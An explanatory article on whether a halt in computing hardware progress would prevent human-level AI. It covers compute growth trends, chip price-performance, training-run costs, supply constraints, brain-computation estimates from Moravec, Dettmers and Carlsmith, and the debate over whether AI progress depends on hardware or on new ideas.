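# Would Hardware Stagnation Block Human-Level AI?

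## What hardware stagnation means and how AI systems use computation

Hardware stagnation is a halt or sharp slowdown in the growth of the computing power available to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Growth this fast cannot continue forever, so researchers ask whether AI could still reach human level (doing essentially every intellectual task as well as people) if hardware stopped improving. They also ask whether more and better hardware would be enough to get it there.

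Some people think that stalled hardware would stop progress. Others think that existing hardware is enough and that researchers lack the right ideas. A third group thinks that both more hardware and new ideas are needed. These people do not always mean the same thing by "stagnation", so they sometimes seem to disagree more than they do, and sometimes less.

AI researchers call an amount of calculation "compute". They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

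### Four things that could stop

Hardware has no single rate of progress. The cost of a transistor, the tiny switch that chips are made of, stopped falling in 2011, as the magazine Asterisk reported in about 2023, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Measured by transistor cost or clock speed, hardware stagnated long ago, but AI chips have kept delivering more performance per dollar. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, launched the P100 in 2016. Its recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which Epoch AI calculates is 37 times more performance per dollar.

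A claim about stagnation therefore has to name the quantity that stands still. There are four main candidates.

The mildest form of stagnation is flat price-performance, where a dollar of hardware stops buying more computation each year. Developers can still get more compute, but only by spending more. Something close to this happened from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, price-performance rose by only 6% a year in that period, while quarterly spending on AI chips went from about $3.8 billion to about $27 billion in 2025 dollars. The supply of new computing capacity still grew roughly sixfold in 2023, also by Epoch AI's count. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and price-performance began to double yearly. Over the three years to the end of 2025, the average gain was 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Because the gains come in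 steps, a flat year or so is weak evidence that they have ended.

If spending is flat, buyers spend the same amount on chips each year. The stock of compute still grows for a while, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in use. For example, if a firm buys 100,000 identical chips every year and scraps each one after five years, its stock grows to 500,000 chips and stays there. If newer chips are faster, the firm's total compute keeps growing after that as they replace older ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the same point about the industry and gives a reason to take the possibility of flat spending seriously. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading companies use most of the world's compute, that investment would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing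 fourfold annually.

A flat stock of compute is a harder limit, since new chips only replace old ones and the world's total stops rising. The stock is far from flat now, having roughly tripled in 2025. Even with a flat stock, one developer could grow at the expense of others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could use five to seven times as much before they had all of it. Nobody would reach that ceiling in practice, but the largest training runs could still grow for a while after the world's stock stopped growing.

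In the last case, the stock of chips shrinks because they fail or leave service faster than factories can replace them. A war or a long break in chip supply could cause this. Existing models would remain as files, but developers would have fewer chips to run them on and would have to drop some work to continue the rest.

### Where the computation goes

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into making the final model. Experimental compute goes into everything before that, including trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. The finished model uses inference compute to answer questions or carry out tasks.

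Public discussion mostly concerns the final training run, and the usual measure of a model's compute covers only that run, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes. The final run is a small part of the compute used for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. This evidence covers only three companies, and it measures spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the gap in operations is probably narrower.

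OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research compute, they used about a twentieth of the company's total.

A company whose stock of computing hardware stopped growing could still make its largest training run several times bigger by cutting back on experiments or serving fewer users, though fewer experiments would probably mean fewer discoveries. The compute used in final training runs can also fall while a company's total compute use rises. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had. Total development compute probably rose, since OpenAI's projected research spending on compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5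 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller final run to new methods of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

Operation counts can mislead for inference too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

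### The size of a training run

Four numbers fix the compute of a training run, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another, which is much of a run. According to Epoch AI, large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed.

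A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak. Some training runs have already reached this size. The largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 overview was that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling this the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI).

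Researchers can also count the operations in training directly. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, every connection in the network needs two operations to make a prediction and four more in the correction step that follows. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion connections and learned from at least 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/1,600 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

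The imaginary run above uses 240 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, it would cost $360 million to $720 million. If price-performance stays flat, a run ten times larger would cost ten times as much, or $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion, and the next tenfold increase would bring the cost to tens of billions. Runs can still grow under flat price-performance, but only as far as investors are willing to pay and the industry can make enough chips.

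### How fast compute is growing now

The fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold in Epoch AI's July overview. It has come from more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI measured each of these from 2018 onward:

| Source of growth | Yearly increase | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | about 33% |
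| Faster chips | 1.41× | about 27% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the three increases multiply. Together they give growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while a direct estimate from the same study gives 4.2-fold. Both are below the headline figure of fivefold, which covers a different period and selection of models, so the shares are only a rough guide to how much each source contributes. Better use of each chip's peak speed may be a fourth source, but it seems to add little, perhaps 1.1-fold a year based on only 22 models.

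On these figures, training compute would still have grown about 2.6-fold a year if chips had stopped getting faster but nothing else had changed. That overstates the growth possible without better chips, because each new generation gave more computing power for the money, which helped buyers afford so many chips. Epoch AI reports that even with chips improving, the cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

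Making training runs longer will probably soon stop helping, whatever happens to hardware. A developer who starts a run later can use better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length it is better to wait and train for a shorter time. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If chips and methods both stopped improving, developers would gain nothing by waiting, and longer runs would make sense again.

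Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed since its peak but is not close to stopping. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Spending on compute is also still rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

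### Better methods and effective compute

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's error to its size, training data and compute, and it is fitted to the results of many training runs. According to Asterisk, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11% in the scaling law that OpenAI found in 2020.

Hardware is only one way to move along that curve. Researchers also find methods that reach the same result with less compute. They combine the two in a measure called effective compute, A × C, where C is physical compute and A is a multiplier for better methods, set to 1 at some starting date. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the operations, A rises from 1 to 3. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, the post-training methods behind GPT-5 let $20 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million,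 about a ninefold saving. The saving varies from test to test, so A has no single exact value.

The effect of stagnation depends heavily on its kind. If price-performance is flat but developers double their spending on the largest training run every year, that run's compute, C, rises 32-fold over five years. If spending is flat too, C stays constant, but effective compute still rises 243-fold over the same period if A triples every year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of recent progress. The table compares both cases with current growth, assuming that A triples yearly in all three and that the starting level is 1.

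| Over five years | C | A × C |
|---|---|---|
| C grows fivefold a year, as now | 3,125 | about 760,000 |
| Price-performance flat, spending doubles yearly | 32 | about 7,800 |
| Price-performance and spending both flat | 1 | 243 |

Even the bottom row is a large gain, but it is very uncertain. The estimate for A's growth ranges from twofold to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 7,800-fold over five years. The gain also holds only if A's growth does not depend on C. Researchers dispute that condition because finding and testing new methods takes compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute 36 such methods had taken.

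### What counts as human level

Human-level AI, as defined at the start, can do essentially every intellectual task as well as people. Many writers call much the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their definitions differ. Brian quotes two of them in an Effective Altruism Forum post written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, requires that people be able to train the AI quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly the cost of a human worker or less.

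Open Philanthropy's definition mentions cost, so it would exclude a system that can do everything a skilled professional can but uses $10,000 of compute for an hour's worth of work. Altman's definition would include that system. If price-performance then stayed flat, only better methods could bring the price down, so hardware stagnation could block human-level AI under Open Philanthropy's definition after it had already arrived under Altman's.

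In late 2026, people disagree about whether some AI systems have already reached human level. They disagree partly about what the systems can do and partly about which tasks and costs should count. Even if human-level AI is already here, stagnant hardware might keep it from mastering the remaining tasks or becoming cheap enough for most people to use.

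## The view that stalled hardware would stop human-level AI

People who think that stalled hardware would stop AI short of human level rely on two premises. One is that hardware sets the pace of AI, so machines gain abilities about as fast as researchers gain computing power. The other is that hardware is running out of ways to improve. Few writers fully accept both. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for the first premise over several decades but rejected the second. Tim Dettmers, who now teaches at Carnegie Mellon, has argued at length for the second, but parts of his argument weaken the first.

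Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if human-level AI needs more compute than the world will have when hardware stops improving. The argument therefore requires an estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs, which people have usually based on the brain.

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec made an early case for this view in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), where he set out to measure computers and nervous systems on one scale. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not convinced. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he took Moravec to be asking for about a million times the power of existing computers, and thought that even a billion times might not be enough with the ideas of the day.

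The best-developed version of the estimate is in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and it starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs do a similar job and need about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and reasoned as follows:

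1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's size relative to the retina) = 100 million MIPS for the brain

This comes to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The second step is the weak one, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much useful calculation per unit of volume as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives a smaller answer. Moravec did that in an earlier calculation, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and got a tenth as much. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give a hundredth as much.

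Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS could have done. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec chose that fraction after seeing the result. A tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match adds little support for his figure.

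Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, modelled the electrical and chemical steps inside neurons and estimated that the brain performs 10²¹ operations per second, ten million times Moravec's figure. He concluded that a technological singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) was unlikely this century. *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, a response on the AI Alignment Forum, disputes how he derived the estimate, and its author added in December 2025 that he was more confident of that criticism than ever.

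The choice between these estimates matters more than any forecast about chips. If one operation counts as one instruction, a single Nvidia H100, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, has ten times the computing power that Moravec estimates for the brain. Matching Dettmers's estimate would take a million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that total H100 production in 2024 was one to two million. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as one brain performs in about 160,000 years by Moravec's estimate, or in about six days by Dettmers's.

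If Moravec's figure is right, developers would have far more compute than a brain uses even if hardware stopped improving today. Human-level AI could still be out of reach, but only because learning takes much more calculation than running a finished mind, or because something other than hardware is missing. If Dettmers's figure is right, stalled hardware might well prevent human-level AI, at least by any method that has to match the brain operation for operation.

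### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's main evidence that hardware sets the pace comes from the history of his own field. He wrote that 1 MIPS was enough for a computer vision program to track a white line in real time. At 10 MIPS, programs could follow complicated grey patches, as guided bombs did, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road.

More computing power also changed how people built programs. At the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, programmers wrote descriptions of letter shapes by hand for programs that read printed text. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples.

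Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. By his account, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Researchers had used the gains to buy cheaper machines. A computer with most of a MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s. A 1 MIPS machine cost $100,000 in the early 1980s (Digital Equipment's Vax), about $10,000 a few years later (a Sun workstation), and $1,000 by 1990 (a personal computer). Military funding had shrunk after the Vietnam War, and the number of research groups had grown, so each group bought a smaller machine. He also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

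The computing power available to AI programs began to grow again around 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years machines began to recognise continuous speech and drive long distances on roads. In 1996 a program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

This is a real but unusual case of stagnation. Price-performance was rising quickly, but the compute available to each program stayed flat because spending on each machine fell about as fast as chips improved.

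Chess offers a rough comparison. Computer companies wanted publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the freeze, and chess programs went from weak play to beating the world champion. Moravec attributes this progress to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. But chess suits brute search better than most tasks, so vision or language might have gained less from the same machines.

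Other things besides hardware changed around 1990. Sphinx II, the Carnegie Mellon speech program that Moravec cites, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, so it needed data as well as speed. During the decades of the freeze, researchers also worked out several methods that became practical only on later hardware.

The episode is good evidence that too little compute can hold back results for decades, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a halt today. Moravec rated 1 MIPS as barely the power of an insect, while a single chip now exceeds his estimate for a human. A freeze at 1 MIPS therefore cannot show what would happen if hardware froze at today's level.

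McCarthy also wrote in 1976 that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that this kind of view might seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time.

### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

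The most quoted statement of the first premise is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from a general method, usually search or learning, that keeps improving as it gets more computation. His examples are from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

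Sutton was comparing methods, not claiming that AI would stop if chips stopped improving. But he explained the pattern by the steadily falling cost of computation. Researchers who build in their own knowledge plan as if their computers will stay the same, and for seventy years that was a mistake. If computation stopped getting cheaper, careful hand-built design might be worthwhile again. His history would then describe only how AI advanced while computation was getting cheaper, leaving open how it would advance afterwards.

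Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks' structure and assembling their data. Networks that label photographs, for example, succeed partly because their designers built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it appears in another part of the picture. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including this human labour and the electricity. He added that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, was slowing, so researchers could not count on ever more computation for Sutton's general methods.

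Some of Brooks's examples have held up better than others. As Sutton would have expected, developers now rely more on size and data than they did in 2019 and build less knowledge of images or grammar into their networks. But they still put great effort into data and training methods, which Brooks would have expected. Neither essay gives a way to measure how much of the progress came from this effort and how much from greater size and more data.

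### Dettmers's argument and Fu's answers

Dettmers agrees with Brooks about the slowdown and goes much further. He is known for methods of running AI models on numbers stored in fewer bits, so he has worked directly on one of the main sources of recent chip gains. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 10 December 2025) argues that writers on AI treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it is a physical process.

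Dan Fu answered a week later. He teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads kernel work at Together AI, a company that sells AI computing. Kernels are the low-level programs that run on a GPU. Together AI summarised his reply in *Research POV* (2025), and the two men debated the question on The MAD Podcast in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026).

Dettmers begins with the need to move data from a chip's memory to the circuits that calculate with it. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for calculation, but he argues that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. For example, larger caches, the memory closest to the calculating circuits, use the same technology as the smallest ones but are slower because they are further away. He writes that memory already fills almost all of a modern chip, and that a designer who added more calculating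 circuits could not keep them supplied with data. Figures from Asterisk support his argument. Over about twenty years, the peak speed of processors rose 90,000-fold, while the speed of standard memory rose 30-fold.

Fu answers that developers waste most of their chips' capacity. Advanced training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% of peak speed, and finished models often run below 10%. He thinks designing software and hardware together can recover much of the wasted capacity.

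Dettmers could reply that he would expect chips to sit idle if memory is too slow. The disagreement is about how much of this idle time can be avoided, and at least some of it can. FlashAttention, a method Fu worked on, computes the same result while accessing memory less often, and tripled the training speed of GPT-2, a small model. According to Asterisk, this was probably an unusually good case.

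The efficiency gains Fu describes are limited, however. A training run at 20% of peak speed can become at most five times faster on the same chips, and frontier training compute grows that much in one year. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large runs, which leaves even less room for improvement. There is more room in running deployed models, where going from 5% to 50% would let the same hardware serve ten times as many users.

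Dettmers then argues that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. He points to physics, where experiments cost billions and still leave dark matter unexplained, and says that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. AI's scaling laws follow the same pattern, since each further cut in error requires multiplying the compute.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a 2020 preprint, extrapolated from published results and concluded that the field was approaching the limit of what anyone could afford. Frontier training compute has kept growing rapidly since. The extrapolation may have been right, but investors were willing to pay far more than people expected.

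Dettmers says that this did not matter in the past because GPUs also improved exponentially, so developers got steady progress for roughly linear costs. That explanation does not fit the record well, since the cost of frontier training runs was rising 3.5-fold a year even while chips improved. Stalled chips would make already costly growth more expensive.

His boldest claim is that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He acknowledges that later chips are faster but attributes the gains to features that designers can add only once, such as Tensor Cores (circuits built for the multiplications that AI uses), memory stacked close to the processor, and lower precision (fewer bits for each number). Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 lets a chip do more operations with the same circuits, but a number needs at least one bit.

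Fu said that training in 4-bit numbers was a gain still to come. Six months later, *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nvidia's 4-bit format could handle both training and inference at close to 16-bit accuracy. Nvidia was describing its own product, but if the claim holds up, Fu was right that Dettmers had dismissed a gain before most developers had used it. This does not refute Dettmers's larger point, because four bits can encode only sixteen values and the number of bits can be halved at most twice more.

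Dettmers expected improvements to racks, the cabinets in which dozens of chips work as one machine, to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concluded that developers had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He suspected that a plateau had already begun with Google's latest Gemini model.

Fu replied that models are a lagging indicator, because developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had hardly begun to contribute. He was right about the timing, since OpenAI's first model from a training run of that size, GPT-6 Astra, did not come out until 2026.

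Part of Dettmers's essay undermines the premise that hardware determines how fast AI improves. He notes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with modest resources, have come close to the best models, and he warns that expensive data centres could become a liability if better software beats scale. His own work also counts against the premise. His January 2026 post *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* describes how a small team that began with 32 GPUs trained a programming model to match a much larger one on code from a chosen project. But the team's model learned from the larger model's output, so it relied on compute that somebody else had already paid for.

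The argument about chips also could not support everything his title claims. His definition of AGI includes physical as well as intellectual work, and he doubts that robots will manage the physical work because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. Human-level AI does not require such robots if it means AI that can do essentially every intellectual task. On the podcast, both men said that AI agents were already very useful, and Dettmers has written elsewhere that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

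### What the data say about chips

The simplest test of Dettmers's claim is how much computation a dollar buys. That amount has recently grown by an average of 49% a year, and it grew 37-fold from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300, so price-performance has not been flat since 2018.

Dettmers would attribute most of this to one-off features, and the totals alone don't rule that out. If each halving of precision doubles a chip's speed, and the 37-fold gain includes three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, then precision explains a factor of eight. The remaining factor of about 4.6 over nine years is roughly 18% a year. Some of that came from Tensor Cores and other features on his list, so the underlying rate may be lower still. On these assumptions, chips continue to improve without the one-off gains, but much more slowly than buyers are used to.

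Hardware designers have also kept finding one-off gains, and Dettmers himself lists six. If they find a new one every couple of years, buyers see steady improvement. He thinks there are none left to find, and extrapolating the past trend can't show whether he is right.

Transistors are fairly close to their physical limits. Asterisk describes two that might take effect around 2030. A transistor works by switching a current on and off, and the energy this takes falls as the transistor shrinks. When the switching energy gets close to the energy of random heat motion, the transistor starts to switch by accident. A 2015 estimate put that point at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres for silicon. The other limit comes from the ultraviolet light used to print circuits, which cannot draw details much finer than its wavelength. The head of the industry's planning body expected manufacturers to exhaust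 this method around 2029.

Designers can make a chip more powerful without shrinking its parts. Asterisk estimated that stacking transistors in layers could raise their density at least tenfold by 2030, and that chips designed for a single purpose could be up to ten times faster. But stacked layers trap heat, and memory loses data when it gets hot.

Energy sets a broader limit, because a data centre can supply only so much power and remove only so much heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the most computation that the current type of chip could ever do per unit of energy. Their central estimate was about 200 times what chips achieved at the time, with a wide margin of error. That leaves much room for progress, but if efficiency improved by 49% a year, chips would reach the limit in about 13 years.

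Engineers have wrongly predicted before that chips would stop shrinking. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles explaining why chips could not shrink much further. They worried about the wavelength of light, stray atoms, leaking signals and heat. Laboratories already had solutions, and manufacturers adopted them when needed. A second wave of articles came in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres, and chips went on shrinking. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to expect no limit, because today's parts, unlike those of the 1970s, are within a small factor of the size of atoms.

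Forecasts based on memory have also done badly. In about 2023, Asterisk published a calculation that training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if memory speed became the limiting factor. On that forecast, a model of the scale then expected for GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. By 2025, Grok 4 had used 10 to 30 times as much compute as the article's estimate for GPT-4. Developers had spread their models over many more chips, each with its own fast memory, and had written software that moved less data.

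### Factories, memory and electricity

Compute could also stop growing because the world cannot build enough chips and data centres, however good the chips are. Epoch AI looked at this in 2025 by estimating lead times, the delay between planning a project and using it:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
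| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times slow growth because investors fund one expansion and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next. If each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the wait, the delays accumulate. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion at the time and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to do so in 2035.

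The figures are rough, and the same article gives the extra delay per tenfold expansion as about a year in one place and eight months in another. Companies can also build faster than average. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although Meta expects its much larger Hyperion site to take four to five years.

So far there is little sign of the slowdown in spending on compute, which is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, faster than the forecast 2.2-fold. But growth in chip sales has slowed from its 2023 peak.

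The hardware shortages of 2026 are mostly supply problems. In a podcast interview in March, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, warned of an enormous shortage of memory. He expected the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. He also said that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, although old chips normally lose value as better ones appear. The newer Blackwell chips offered much more computation per dollar, so the H100's value most likely rose because buyers could not get enough chips of any kind.

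Money could ease some of this. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's 2025 earnings could pay for everything that TSMC, which makes its chips, had invested over the previous three years. The industry can therefore afford many more factories. But chip makers will build them only if they believe demand will last the decade or more it takes a factory to repay its cost, and even then construction takes years.

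Patel thought that the United States could supply enough electricity for data centres. By November the concern had shifted to politics. SemiAnalysis (2026) judged that construction for 2027 was largely certain, but that a long freeze on permits in Texas had become the biggest threat to the American build-out in 2028. Developers could build elsewhere, though this would cause some delay.

More factories, power plants and permits end a supply shortage, usually within a few years, and the new chips are as good as before. A physical limit on chips lasts until somebody invents a different kind of chip. The two limits can affect each other, though, because chip makers pay for research out of sales. If a shortage or a loss of confidence held sales flat for long, chips would probably improve more slowly as well.

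### Dettmers's forecast a year later

Dettmers's "maybe one, maybe two" years run out between December 2026 and December 2027. The one-year estimate looks wrong. Frontier training compute was still growing about fivefold a year in Epoch AI's latest figures, and most of the construction for 2027 is already certain, so it is hard to see what would halt growth within weeks. The two-year estimate could still prove right, but physical infeasibility is not the most likely cause of a slowdown by then. Hesitant investors, scarce memory or refused permits could each slow growth sooner.

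His suspicion of a plateau has held up less well. A year after he wrote, people were arguing about whether some systems had already reached human level, a debate that would be unlikely if models had stopped improving in 2025.

The claim about GPUs is the hardest to judge, because Blackwell's gains came partly from 4-bit arithmetic and tighter connections within a rack, which he expected to stop yielding improvements. The chips that follow Blackwell will be a better test. If they offer little more computation per dollar once buyers have moved to 4-bit numbers, he will have been right about price-performance. Developers could still buy more chips, and the growth of AI would then depend on how much they were willing to spend.

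## The view that existing hardware is enough and ideas are missing

If AI lacks ideas rather than computing power, hardware stagnation would hardly matter. Researchers would build human-level AI once they learned what to compute, and faster chips would help them little until then.

John McCarthy held this view for at least thirty years, from his 1976 comments on Moravec to *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for general readers. In the later work, he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

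McCarthy argued that whenever a program needs a lot of computation to match a person at a task, its designers do not understand the mental mechanisms that would do it efficiently. Chess programs, for example, used vast searches in place of understanding. Programs for the board game Go still played badly in 2007. He thought they lacked the human habit of dividing the board into areas, analysing each one, and then working out how the areas affect one another.

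Computer Go has since provided a partial test of McCarthy's claim. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players after playing millions of games against itself. Its designers had new ideas, as McCarthy expected, but they did not program in the mechanism he described, and training took a great deal of computation. McCarthy could have replied that people still do not understand Go. That reply would make his claim hard to test, because any success that took heavy computation would count as further evidence of missing understanding. It would also assume that an efficient method exists for everything people do well.

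The philosopher David Chalmers took a similar but weaker view in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote that the biggest bottleneck was "software, not hardware", and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts that extended hardware trends. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

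Chalmers had some reason to give hardware little weight, because computing capacity had grown roughly a billionfold since 1970 and machine intelligence had not improved to match. Moravec's explanation, that programs were stuck at 1 MIPS, covers only the first twenty of those forty years.

### What the brain shows

The main evidence for this view is the human brain, which does everything human-level AI would have to do on about 20 watts. A computer that can do as much useful calculation as a brain should be powerful enough, given the right software.

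Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

The method he trusted most counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. He used wide ranges for each quantity:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

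A second method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

The third method sets an upper limit from physics. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith did not think this argument was conclusive, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to be above the limit. The fourth method, which he discussed only briefly, compares how much information brains and computers can move around.

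Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ is therefore at the upper end of the range Carlsmith considered plausible.

In 2020, reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP per second took about ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, at roughly $10,000 each. A single H100 now has that peak speed. Large training runs usually reach only part of a chip's peak speed, and at that rate two or three H100s would be needed. Estimates based on counting synapses go as high as 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would take a hundred H100s even at full speed. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

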